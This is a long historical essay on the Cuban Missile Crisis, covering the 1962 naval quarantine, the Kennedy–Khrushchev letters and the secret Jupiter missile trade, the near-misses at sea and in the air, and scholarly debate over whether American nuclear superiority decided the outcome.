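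## What the naval quarantine could and could not stop

Kennedy wanted the quarantine to keep more missiles from reaching Cuba and to get Khrushchev to remove the ones already there. American warships could block new shipments without Khrushchev's consent, but they could do nothing directly about the missiles on land.

Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) why the second task was harder. Deterrence involves setting the stage and waiting. A driver who parks across a road leaves an oncoming driver to decide whether to crash. But if the oncoming driver wants the parked car moved, threatening to crash is less convincing, because he can still stop. The threat works only if he is going so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision. Compellence therefore usually means starting something harmful or dangerous and continuing until the opponent complies.

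Once Kennedy's September warnings had failed, as Schelling puts it, the missiles "could sit waiting", and Kennedy had to make the next move.

A compellent threat also needs a deadline, since otherwise the opponent can delay indefinitely. It has to make clear how much the opponent must give up, because a demand to "go back", unlike a demand to "stop", raises the question of how far. The opponent needs some assurance that giving way will end the matter. Khrushchev might reasonably have feared that if he removed the missiles, Kennedy would next demand Castro's removal.

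At sea, Kennedy could still use deterrence. He announced the quarantine on the evening of 22 October, and it took effect at ten in the morning on 24 October, Washington time. Schelling says this gave the Soviet government about 48 hours to tell its captains whether to seek a collision. (It was nearer 39, though most ships needed longer to reach the American line.)

### The proclamation and the vote in Washington

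Kennedy signed the order on the evening of 23 October. The text, Kennedy's *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), prohibited the delivery of:

- surface-to-surface missiles, such as the MRBMs and IRBMs;
- bombers, with the bombs, rockets and guided missiles they carry;
- warheads for any of these;
- the equipment needed to support or operate them;
- anything else the secretary of defense might add.

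The quarantine's list of prohibited items did not include antiaircraft missiles, fighter aircraft, tanks or troops, which made up much of the Soviet force in Cuba. Khrushchev could have kept sending conventional forces to defend the island.

Officers could order any ship heading for Cuba to identify itself, stop and submit to a search. If they believed it was carrying prohibited weapons, they were to direct it, where possible, to another destination of the captain's choice, and to seize it only if he refused. A Soviet captain could therefore obey without letting Americans see his cargo. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, if a ship ignored all signals, the Navy was to fire across its bow and then, if necessary, damage a non-vital part such as the rudder.

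Kennedy called the operation a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war in international law. His own officials had recently rejected Republican calls for a blockade of Cuba on those grounds, as the political scientist Alexander George recalls in his chapter of George, Hall and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971). The operation also differed from a traditional blockade, which stops trade in general, because it stopped only certain weapons. The Soviet government called it piracy. Schelling points out that this also fell short of calling it war, and that the Soviet statement did not directly address the demand to remove the missiles.

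Kennedy took his legal authority partly from the Organization of American States, whose council passed a resolution on 23 October. The resolution, forwarded to the United Nations in Mora's *Letter dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General* (1962), relied on a 1947 treaty that allowed the American republics to act together against threats other than armed attack. It called for the immediate withdrawal of the missiles. It recommended that members take all measures, including armed force, to stop Cuba from receiving more weapons and to prevent the missiles already there "from ever becoming an active threat". A naval quarantine could not achieve that last aim, so Kennedy could also have cited the resolution to justify an air strike.

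The vote was 19 to none, with Uruguay abstaining, and accounts often call it unanimous because no country voted against. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* describes a slow session in which many ambassadors were waiting for instructions from home. A telegram from the Mexican Foreign Ministry (1962) says that Mexico, Brazil and Bolivia abstained on the part about using force, before Mexico and Brazil voted for the whole resolution. Some Latin American governments were evidently more willing to demand the missiles' removal than to approve force against them.

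### Why Kennedy let fuel and food through

In his speech on 22 October, Kennedy said that the United States was not, for the time being, denying Cubans the necessities of life, as the Soviets had tried to do in Berlin in 1948. Stopping food shipments would have spoiled that contrast and might have encouraged Khrushchev to cut off supplies to West Berlin.

Whether to block fuel was a closer decision. Adlai Stevenson argued strongly for leaving it out, and McNamara saw it as a step the president could add if the first measures failed. The Joint Chiefs had wanted a complete blockade from the start. On 26 October they approved a paper that listed a fuel ban among the possible next steps, although they preferred an attack.

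Banning weapons rather than fuel limited how much pressure the quarantine could apply. Schelling compares a blockade to a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of throwing him out. Nobody gets hurt on the first day, but the discomfort builds up. A ban on fuel would have worked this way, but Cubans could live indefinitely without more missiles, so the quarantine as Kennedy first imposed it did very little cumulative harm. It pressured Khrushchev mainly by suggesting that Kennedy might do something worse.

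### Which ships turned back and which went on

The Navy set the quarantine line 500 miles north and east of Cuba and patrolled it with 20 cruisers and destroyers. An aircraft carrier equipped to hunt submarines sailed behind them with its own escorts.

McNamara wanted close control over these ships. Late on 23 October he went to the Navy's command centre in the Pentagon and questioned Admiral Anderson. Anderson remembered joking that McNamara should go back to his quarters and leave the Navy to handle it. Gilpatric, who was also there, remembered Anderson telling McNamara that it was none of his business.

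By then, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, Moscow had ordered most of the ships bound for Cuba to turn round, including two carrying IRBMs. American naval intelligence and the National Security Agency noticed signs of this that evening, but suspected a trick and waited to be sure. When the ExComm met the next morning, its members thought the ships were still coming. Then McCone received word that six had stopped or reversed course. Rusk quietly told a colleague that they were "eyeball to eyeball" and "the other fellow just blinked".

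Moscow had sent its orders many hours earlier, before the quarantine began, but his remark helped create a lasting story of a clash averted at the last minute.

By dawn on 25 October, 14 ships were sailing away from the line. Five tankers, a cargo ship and two passenger ships were still heading for Cuba. Kennedy let one of the tankers, the *Bucharest*, through without a search. The next day the Navy boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter with a Greek crew. The ExComm had chosen it because searching it would show that the Americans meant to enforce the quarantine, without their having to put armed sailors aboard a Soviet ship. The boarding party cleared it to continue.

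The *Aleksandrovsk*, which carried the IRBM warheads, was so close to Cuba that Moscow told it to keep going. It reached port early on 24 October according to the official history, or on 23 October according to Norris.

| Soviet cargo | Where it was when the quarantine began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| MRBMs, their launchers and warheads | On the island | Soviet crews went on preparing them |
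| IRBM warheads | In a Cuban port | The crew never unloaded them |
| IRBMs | At sea | The ships turned back |
| Fuel | At sea | Tankers continued to Cuba |

No IRBM reached Cuba, leaving Moscow without 16 of the 40 launchers it had planned. This was a considerable success for deterrence, especially since Khrushchev had told a visitor in September that Soviet ships would keep going even under fire. The Navy did not have to search or seize any ship carrying missiles.

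American officials did not know how well the quarantine had worked. On 27 October, Garthoff still expected IRBM launchers to become ready at half-built sites, even though the sites had no missiles.

### The case for leaving the missiles alone at first

According to George, Kennedy thought a private protest would reveal that the Americans had found the missiles without giving Khrushchev a reason to remove them, and that Khrushchev might respond by hurrying to finish the sites. An air strike would give him a reason to act, but it would also kill Soviet soldiers. The quarantine let Kennedy begin the confrontation without shooting and keep personal control of what happened next.

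The quarantine also left Khrushchev with a decision to make before anyone had died. A blockade, in Schelling's words, "puts the decision up to the other side". Khrushchev could avoid a clash just by radioing his ships. After an air strike, he would have had to decide whether to retaliate, with his generals and allies watching.

Kennedy was relying on his judgement of Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy later wrote that the president considered Khrushchev a rational man who would change his position if he had enough time and saw that the Americans were determined. But Kennedy did not expect words to convince him. During an earlier dispute, he had complained that Khrushchev ignored what people said: "He has to see you move." Sending out the fleet let Kennedy act without committing himself to war.

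Finally, the quarantine let Kennedy escalate or stop. McNamara told the ExComm on 18 October that a blockade would "maintain the options", since the president could later ban fuel or order an air strike. Kennedy could also call off the quarantine, whereas an air strike could not be undone. Schelling thinks being able to stop is essential to compellence, because an opponent has no incentive to comply if the punishment will continue anyway. According to a note in *United States. Proclamation 3504* (1963), Kennedy terminated the authority for the quarantine on 20 November, by which time Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the bombers as well as the missiles.

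### The objection that delay let the Soviets finish

Anderson, whose staff had to plan the blockade, told McNamara that it would lock the barn door after the horse had been stolen. He expected it to cause a confrontation with the Soviet Union instead of Cuba, while the missiles could still be fired. LeMay said that stopping only offensive weapons would be "pure disaster". On 20 October Taylor told Kennedy that the 23rd was the last chance to bomb the missiles before some of them were ready. After that, he said, the Soviets would camouflage the sites and the Americans could not find them.

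By Garthoff's count, 20 of the 24 MRBM launchers were fully operational on 27 October. The quarantine did not prevent this, because the crews already had what they needed.

Yet the quarantine itself caused little of the lost time. Statsenko's records suggest that about 20 launchers were essentially ready on the morning of 23 October, the day Taylor wanted to strike and a day before the quarantine began. The Soviets had made much of their progress during the week when Kennedy's advisers debated in secret. To catch most of the launchers unready, Kennedy would have had to attack within the first few days. But even on 21 October, American intelligence had located only 30 of the 48 missiles it believed were in Cuba. Kennedy said afterwards that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently.

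The military's deadline was also less definite than it sounded. On 28 October, five days after the date Taylor had given as the last chance for a strike, LeMay told his colleagues that the last chance would be the next day. Taylor had been talking about the first missiles to become ready and LeMay about the last. An attack became more dangerous with each day of waiting, but there was no single day after which it was impossible.

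Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, still believed in 1969 that an air strike had been the only effective way to remove the missiles. He thought Kennedy had got them out without one only through remarkable luck.

### What George thought the quarantine lacked

George accepts part of this criticism. He considers the blockade a fairly strong way to stop further shipments but a weak way to remove missiles that had already arrived. He is writing about coercive diplomacy, the use of threats and limited pressure to persuade an opponent to undo something without a fight. Its strongest form, the ultimatum, combines a clear demand, a time limit and a believable threat of severe punishment. In the weaker form, which he calls "try-and-see", a government makes its demand, takes one limited step and waits for a reaction before deciding on another.

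Kennedy began with a weaker form of pressure. In his speech on 22 October, he clearly demanded the removal of the missiles but set no deadline. He called the quarantine an initial step and said that "further action will be justified" if work on the sites continued, but he did not say what that action would be.

The ExComm had discussed an ultimatum, but only as a warning before an air strike. Sorensen tried to write one to Khrushchev but gave up, having decided that no great power could accept such a letter and that it might even provoke a Soviet attack. According to George, nobody proposed using the threat of an air strike to make the blockade more effective. When McNamara spoke of maintaining the options, he meant that the United States could still bomb Cuba later, not that it should use that possibility to frighten Khrushchev. The advisers never settled whether a failed blockade should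 lead directly to an air strike or to a series of smaller steps.

George sees a conflict between putting pressure on Khrushchev and avoiding an accidental war. Letting the *Bucharest* pass and choosing the *Marucla* to search made a clash less likely but also made the quarantine less alarming. There were also signs that the aim was becoming more modest. On 25 October Taylor told the Chiefs that Rusk was now saying the blockade would have succeeded if it kept out offensive weapons. If Taylor reported him accurately, Rusk's standard for success would have left 24 launchers in Cuba.

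George's other missing element was an inducement. Kennedy expected to make some concession to get the missiles removed, but he thought Khrushchev would ask for too much until convinced of American determination. Robert Kennedy told the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger that concessions had to come at the end of negotiations, not the beginning. A promise not to invade Cuba would also give Khrushchev the assurance that Schelling considers necessary, in this case that withdrawing the missiles would not expose Castro to attack.

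On 25 October, Khrushchev decided to offer to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and the Presidium approved. This was two days before Kennedy issued the deadline and stronger threat that George credits him with improvising. George could not have known of Khrushchev's decision in 1971. The timing suggests that the quarantine, together with the American forces visibly gathering around Cuba, was already putting more pressure on Khrushchev than the term "try-and-see" implies.

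## How the missiles were removed

On 25 October, Khrushchev proposed trading the missiles for a firm American guarantee not to attack Cuba, and he assured the Presidium that this would not be capitulation. According to one notetaker's record, the University of Maryland's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), he argued that the guarantee would save the island for another two or three years. He also argued that the Soviet Union could still strike the United States from its own territory and could send missiles to Cuba again later if it needed to.

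Khrushchev hoped to withdraw only the MRBMs and leave the other missiles in Cuba. According to Malin's notes of the same meeting, held by the University of Maryland, he was willing to let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling. His colleagues agreed to all this before anyone had consulted Castro. American officials knew none of this. That day the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, sent Rusk a note headed "Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay", which is reproduced in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*.

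### Khrushchev's two letters

In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, Kennedy complained about the false Soviet assurances but made no offer. Khrushchev's long reply the next day contained a vaguely worded offer. In that reply, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) still insisted that the weapons in Cuba were defensive. He argued that a cannon defends a frontier until someone masses troops behind it, and that missiles without troops can destroy a country but not attack it. He compared the two leaders to men pulling on a knotted rope, who might tighten the knot until neither could untie it.

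Khrushchev then proposed that each side make a declaration. The Soviet Union would say that its ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, and the United States would say that it would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who meant to. After that, he wrote, Cuba would no longer need Soviet military specialists. He did not promise to remove the missiles, and he did not mention inspection.

By 27 October Khrushchev thought an American invasion had become less likely, and he raised his price. If the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he told the Presidium, "we will end up victorious", according to the notes at the University of Maryland. He dropped Pakistan from the letter he dictated, which Moscow radio broadcast that afternoon. The terms in Khrushchev's *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* were much more precise:

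- The Soviet Union would remove the weapons in Cuba that Kennedy regarded as offensive.
- The United States would remove its "analogous means" from Turkey.
- Both would finish within a month at most.
- Inspectors trusted by the UN Security Council would check the work in both countries, if Cuba and Turkey allowed it.
- Moscow would promise not to invade Turkey, and Washington would promise not to invade Cuba.

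Kennedy found this offer hard to refuse. Blanton reports for the Cold War International History Project that Kennedy said that day that "you don't have a very good war" if the record shows that a trade over Turkey could have removed the missiles from Cuba. But accepting the offer openly would have meant giving up an ally's missiles under threat.

Kennedy replied mainly to Khrushchev's first letter, and defined its offer more clearly than Khrushchev had. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), he required the Soviets first to stop work on the bases and make the weapons inoperable, then to remove the weapons under UN supervision and agree to safeguards against sending more. Once the UN had made adequate arrangements to enforce these terms, the United States would end the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba".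 He did not mention Turkey, although he offered to discuss easing tension between NATO and the Soviet bloc.

Kennedy promised less than Khrushchev had wanted. He did not agree to stop supporting Cuban exiles, and his promise would not bind him until the UN arrangements were in place.

### Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin

Kennedy dealt with the Jupiter missiles in Turkey privately. That evening he met eight advisers in his office, where Rusk suggested telling Dobrynin that there could be no bargain over the Jupiters, but that the president was determined to remove them once the crisis was over. Bundy later wrote that the group agreed at once to tell nobody else, and that any Soviet reference to the assurance would cancel it.

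Robert Kennedy delivered the message at the Justice Department at 7.45 p.m. The two men left different accounts of what he said.

Dobrynin cabled Moscow that when he asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. According to the cable, Kennedy said the United States would need four or five months to withdraw the bases and could say nothing about it in public. The National Security Archive prints the cable beside the American versions. But in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any quid pro quo. He also wrote that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in four or five months, but someone crossed that sentence out by hand.

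Their accounts also differ on what was said three days later, when Robert Kennedy returned a letter Dobrynin had brought from Khrushchev that put the arrangement in writing. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1962) reported that Robert Kennedy had twice confirmed an "understanding" about the bases but feared that such a letter might one day surface and ruin his political career. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he told Dobrynin there could never be any deal over Turkey, and that Dobrynin agreed.

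Dobrynin is the more believable witness. He had little reason to invent an American promise that his government could soon test, and Robert Kennedy had a strong reason to keep it out of the files. In 1989 Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal. Sorensen had cut this before the diary was published as *Thirteen Days*.

The message was in substance a bargain, although Bundy and Rusk maintained that it was only information about something Kennedy already meant to do. Kennedy would remove the Jupiters only after Khrushchev had removed his missiles, and only if Khrushchev kept quiet about it.

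Robert Kennedy also made a threat. By his own account, he said that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would, and that he needed a commitment by the next day. Dobrynin described the deadline as a request. He also reported that Robert Kennedy expected the Soviets to retaliate somewhere in Europe if the Americans bombed Cuba. Lebow and Stein find this admission remarkable, because a government that wants its threat believed does not usually point out how much it would suffer by carrying it out. They think he was both threatening war and asking Khrushchev to help avoid it.

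Kennedy had a further concession in reserve. He had Rusk prepare Andrew Cordier, a former UN official at Columbia University, to ask Secretary-General U Thant to publicly propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Kennedy could then have accepted the trade as a UN proposal. Rusk disclosed the plan only in 1987, and Kennedy never had to decide whether to use it, so it is good evidence that he was considering an open trade but does not prove he would have made one.

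### The broadcast of 28 October

When the Presidium met on 28 October, Khrushchev confirmed an order to strike back if the Americans attacked, then agreed to dismantle the missiles. Dobrynin's report of the offer on the Jupiters and Robert Kennedy's deadline appears only later in the session notes at the University of Maryland. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he learned of either, so the timing does not show that threats mattered more than concessions.

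In his memoirs, however, Khrushchev treats Dobrynin's report as the climax of the crisis and says Robert Kennedy warned that the American army might seize power. Dobrynin's cable mentions only generals "itching for a fight". The notes are too brief to rule out that the report reached Khrushchev while he was still dictating his answer to Kennedy.

In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) announced that he had ordered the weapons "which you described as offensive" to be dismantled, crated and returned to the Soviet Union. He said UN representatives could verify the work. He treated Kennedy's conditional assurance not to invade Cuba as a promise already given, and he did not mention Turkey. Radio Moscow broadcast the letter the same day.

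| Term | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union removes its offensive weapons under UN supervision and sends no more | Public letters | The missiles left, but UN inspectors never checked the sites |
| The United States ends the quarantine | Public letter | Kennedy lifted it on 20 November |
| The United States gives assurances against invading Cuba | Public letter, conditional on UN arrangements | It never invaded, but never formalised the pledge |
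| The United States removes the Jupiters from Turkey in four or five months | Secret and oral | The last ones left in April 1963 |

### What the secrecy concealed

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that NATO had formally approved the missiles in Turkey, and that announcing their removal would tear the alliance apart. Bundy gave a similar reason for secrecy, citing the harm of a public bargain made under pressure and apparently at Turkey's expense. Secrecy also protected the Kennedys at home, as Robert Kennedy's worry about his career shows.

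The arrangement was much better for Kennedy than for Khrushchev. Kennedy could claim to have removed the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, which he denied planning to do. Although Khrushchev could say he had saved Cuba, he could not announce that the United States had also agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, the one concession he had told the Presidium would make him the victor.

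Kennedy's officials later denied the trade, Rusk in cables to American ambassadors and McNamara in testimony to Congress. Others blamed Adlai Stevenson for the idea of trading the Jupiters, a convenient target because he had openly favoured concessions. Before the quarantine he had suggested neutralising Cuba or giving up the American naval base at Guantánamo, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. An article in the *Saturday Evening Post* attacked him for his advice. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) cites later accounts that Kennedy had conferred with the article's writers, although he wrote to Stevenson regretting the "unfortunate fuss".

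Even the secret CIA study of 1964 attributed Khrushchev's failure partly to American unwillingness to give him "substantial concessions". Readers who believed this would naturally conclude that a president can make a nuclear rival retreat by threatening force and conceding nothing. Foreign Policy argues that such false lessons shaped American policy for a generation and encouraged reliance on force over negotiation.

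The secrecy distorted the history, but its effect on later decisions is harder to establish. McNamara, Bundy and Rusk all knew about the Jupiter trade and later advised President Johnson to fight in Vietnam, so ignorance of the trade cannot explain their advice. Ignorance may have influenced Johnson, who was not at the meeting where they agreed to the trade.

### Events the leaders did not control

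On 27 October, while Kennedy and his advisers were discussing how to reply to Khrushchev, Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the American military wanted to return fire if it happened again, and that a chain reaction would then be very hard to stop. The Americans did not know who had given the order, and Robert Kennedy's memorandum suggests he thought the Cubans might have been responsible.

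The same day, another U-2 strayed over eastern Siberia. American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that his forces might easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

In the Atlantic, the US Navy was hunting four Soviet submarines. American officials did not know that each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Sailors dropped small explosive charges to signal the submarines to surface. Some packed the charges in cardboard tubes so that they would sink deeper before exploding. Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine B-59, later said the explosions felt like sitting in a barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer.

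According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, calmed him down, and writers have often credited Arkhipov with saving the world.

Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the order controversial. Arkhipov instead said in 1997 that the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He feared that Savitsky might dive by instinct and assume that the plane was attacking. A press report in the National Security Archive collection says that Arkhipov played down his own role and the likelihood of a launch, but the Archive argues that his account implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. Radchenko,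 in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, considers the story contradictory oral history and cites a historian who calls the chance of nuclear war from this incident "exceedingly small".

Castro deliberately added to the danger. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within days, and urged him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) interprets the letter as showing that Castro was willing to sacrifice Cuba for the socialist cause. Khrushchev was horrified, and thought only someone blinded by revolutionary passion could talk like that.

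Historians differ over how much these events mattered. The journalist Michael Dobbs argues that the real danger came from unpredictable events, not from what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted. Voorhees thinks there was never much danger of nuclear war, according to The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*. His view is easier to defend for the U-2 over Cuba and Castro's letter, because war would still have required an order from Kennedy or Khrushchev, and both held back. It is harder to defend for the submarine and the fighters over Alaska, because their crews had nuclear weapons and could have misjudged the situation before either leader knew about it.

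### The dispute that lasted until 20 November

Khrushchev had agreed to return the weapons Kennedy "described as offensive", which left Kennedy to decide which weapons that covered. His quarantine proclamation had listed bombers, so he demanded that the Soviets also remove their Il-28s, light bombers that could reach Florida. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, explains that Khrushchev was by then trying to salvage something from the venture and wanted Kennedy to turn his promise not to invade Cuba into a formal agreement.

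On 28 October, having learned that the two governments had settled his country's future without him, Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba. The Presidium had suggested that Red Cross representatives check ships from a neutral vessel instead, but Castro would not accept inspectors in his ports either. Khrushchev sent Mikoyan to Havana, where he negotiated with the Cuban leaders from 3 to 12 November. Zubok's *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* recounts these difficult talks.

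Without inspectors on land, the Americans checked the withdrawal at sea. Soviet crews carried the missiles on deck and pulled back the covers so that Americans could count them from ships and aircraft. One photograph, reproduced with McAuliffe's *Cuban Missile Crisis CIA Documents* (1992), shows missiles leaving Cuba and the shadow of an American surveillance plane.

The Americans counted 42 missiles. The count matched the Soviet government's declaration and Statsenko's records, which the Americans had not seen, but it was six short of the American estimate. Counting missiles on ships also could not prove that none remained in Cuba. On 1 November Rusk wondered aloud whether the promised withdrawal might be "a gigantic hoax".

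Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs continued to prepare for an invasion, and military readiness peaked on 15 November. Five days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine. Because the UN had never inspected the sites, Kennedy did not feel obliged to formalise his pledge. Both sides kept to the understanding, although a Nixon administration memorandum released by the State Department describes it as implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

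The settlement largely left out the short-range nuclear weapons, some of them on cruise missiles within fifteen miles of Guantánamo. McNamara later insisted that the Americans had never believed Khrushchev had such weapons in Cuba, and he was shocked when a Soviet general described them at a conference in 1992. Coleman shows that McNamara's account is too simple, because Kennedy and his advisers heard on 26 October that the Soviets had launchers in Cuba for rockets that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. On 17 November McCone warned Kennedy that at least four kinds of short-range missile were still there.

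American officials had not detected any warheads, but they knew enough to plan for the possibility that some were in Cuba. Kennedy was more willing to accept this risk than some of his advisers and many members of Congress. Soviet ships took the tactical warheads home in December.

### The hotline

The negotiations had depended on slow communications. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4.43 p.m., and the embassy did not cable its translation until about 7 p.m. Washington received the full text only that night. Radio was quicker, but Khrushchev's broadcast of his 27 October letter made the Turkish trade public and therefore much harder for Kennedy to accept.

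In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which began working at the end of August. It carried typed messages, not telephone calls, so each leader could write privately to the other within minutes and still have time to consider a reply. With such a link, Kennedy could have explained the stray U-2 over Siberia while it was still in the air, though it would not have helped Savitsky, who had lost contact with Moscow.

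## Whether American nuclear superiority decided the outcome

Khrushchev gave up the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance about the Jupiters. There are three common explanations of why he settled for that:

- The United States had so many more nuclear weapons that a nuclear war would have been worse for the Soviet Union, which made Khrushchev less willing to risk one.
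- American ships, aircraft and troops could have enforced the quarantine, bombed the sites or invaded, and Khrushchev had no conventional forces nearby that could stop them.
- Both leaders were so afraid of nuclear war that the size of their arsenals hardly mattered, and Khrushchev found Kennedy's terms acceptable.

The United States was far ahead in both nuclear and conventional forces and was also offering a bargain, so it is hard to tell which of these decided the outcome. An essay in Commentary magazine, written twenty years after the crisis, calls it fruitless to ask which kind of superiority was more decisive. A government losing a conventional fight could in theory turn to nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev would have been much weaker in a nuclear war too.

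This may be too pessimistic, because the explanations imply different things. If the nuclear lead was decisive, Soviet leaders should have worried about it when they decided to retreat, and they should have yielded less once they caught up. If conventional forces were decisive, Khrushchev should have done better where his army was stronger. If fear and the bargain were enough, both leaders should have made concessions, and the American lead should have given Kennedy little comfort.

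Berlin is a partial test of whether local military superiority was enough to decide the outcome. Khrushchev had that advantage there but never used it to seize West Berlin, so it was not enough for him in that case, presumably in part because of American nuclear weapons. The comparison is limited because the United States only had to deter a Soviet move against Berlin, whereas in Cuba it had to compel the Soviets to remove missiles they had already deployed.

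A later dispute suggests that a large nuclear lead was not essential. In 1970, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, President Nixon's government objected to a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba, and Moscow stopped building it. The United States still had the stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean. But the stakes were lower than in 1962, and Moscow already had an understanding with Washington to protect.

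The Presidium notes fit the third explanation best. On 25 October Khrushchev wanted to avoid war and protect Cuba, and he still trusted the missiles based in the Soviet Union. He does not sound like someone who thought the Americans could win a nuclear war without heavy losses. But the notes are short, and a leader who felt outgunned might not have wanted to say so.

### Trachtenberg's study of the two governments

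In 1985, when the first transcripts of the White House tapes were appearing, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined whether American nuclear superiority had played no role in the crisis, a deciding role or something in between. He concluded in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* that the strategic balance had mattered and that nuclear forces can have political influence.

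Trachtenberg found no evidence that Kennedy and his advisers had counted weapons and decided on that basis to be tough, but he thought nuclear inferiority had strongly affected the Soviet leaders. If he is right, superiority could have helped the United States without making anyone in Washington feel confident.

He had to infer this from Soviet behaviour because the Presidium notes were still secret. He also warned that his conclusions revealed little about basic questions of policy, and that historical analysis of the crisis was still at an early stage.

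Khrushchev's public defence of his retreat gives Trachtenberg some support. According to Commentary, on 12 December 1962 he answered critics who called imperialism a "paper tiger" by saying that the tiger had "atomic teeth". This is good evidence that he feared American nuclear weapons, but he might have feared a much smaller arsenal just as much. He wrote in his memoirs that Cuba had shown the importance of building long-range missiles. That suggests numbers mattered to him, though he may have wanted the missiles only to ensure he could retaliate.

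*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of key ExComm members and finds that their choices depended heavily on whether the Soviet Union could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is consistent with Trachtenberg's view that American nuclear superiority gave the advisers little confidence.

### What the participants claimed afterwards

Kennedy's officials began crediting conventional forces with the outcome within weeks. On 16 November 1962 Ball told a meeting of NATO parliamentarians that conventional superiority had spared the United States a choice between using nuclear weapons and retreating. McNamara told NATO ministers early the next year that "Non-nuclear forces were our sword, our nuclear forces were our shield." Bundy said much the same that spring, but by April 1964 he held the milder view that "all kinds of military strength were relevant".

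These officials wanted to persuade the European allies to rely less on early nuclear use and more on conventional forces, and Cuba was a convenient example. De Gaulle, who distrusted that policy, drew the opposite lesson. In January 1963 he said the crisis had shown that American nuclear weapons were the essential guarantee of world peace.

In a joint statement in Time magazine in September 1982, McNamara, Bundy, Rusk, Ball, Gilpatric and Sorensen went further, arguing that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor because a nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides. They said none of them had looked to the nuclear balance for comfort during the crisis.

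Their statement is fairly good evidence of how they felt at the time. McNamara, at least, had dismissed the missiles' effect on the balance on the first day. But the statement cannot establish how Khrushchev felt, and not all their colleagues agreed with it. Dillon, who knew no more about Khrushchev's thinking than they did, later said that "Our nuclear preponderance was essential" and that it had made the Russians back off.

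According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), General Wheeler, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued to President Johnson for Nike-X, a system meant to shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. The version the Chiefs wanted would have protected 25 cities and cost $10 billion over ten years. Wheeler said it would preserve a favourable nuclear balance and "the kind of favorable power environment which helped us during the Cuba missile crisis".

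The notes do not record how he thought it had helped, and nobody seems to have asked. McNamara objected to Nike-X on other grounds. He said that if the Soviets did not respond to it, an American first strike would lead to 70 million Soviet deaths and only 15 million American ones. Moscow could not accept that, he argued, so it would build enough weapons to restore its ability to kill about 80 million Americans. On this argument, any new American lead would be expensive and temporary, but we cannot tell from it whether the lead of 1962 was useful while it lasted.

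The Chiefs were using Cuba to argue for a weapon they wanted, just as McNamara had used it to argue for conventional forces. Wheeler's remark shows that senior officers believed a nuclear lead had political value, but it is weak evidence that they were right.

### Two statistical studies

Political scientists have compared many crises to avoid relying on one ambiguous case. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents from 20 crises, counting each pair once from each side to get 52 "nuclear crisis dyads". States with the larger nuclear arsenal were more likely to win. The result held after he allowed for conventional strength and for the possibility that some states are more likely than others to get into nuclear crises. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome.

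Kroenig's theory treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Suppose backing down would cost each side 10, while a nuclear war would cost one side 100 and the other 200. Standing firm is worthwhile only if

chance of war × cost of war < cost of backing down

Suppose one side would lose 100 in a war and the other 200, and either would lose 10 by backing down. The first can tolerate a risk of war of up to 10 per cent, and the second only 5 per cent. As the danger rises, the side with more to lose in a war gives way first. A larger arsenal could therefore affect resolve without making war attractive to anyone.

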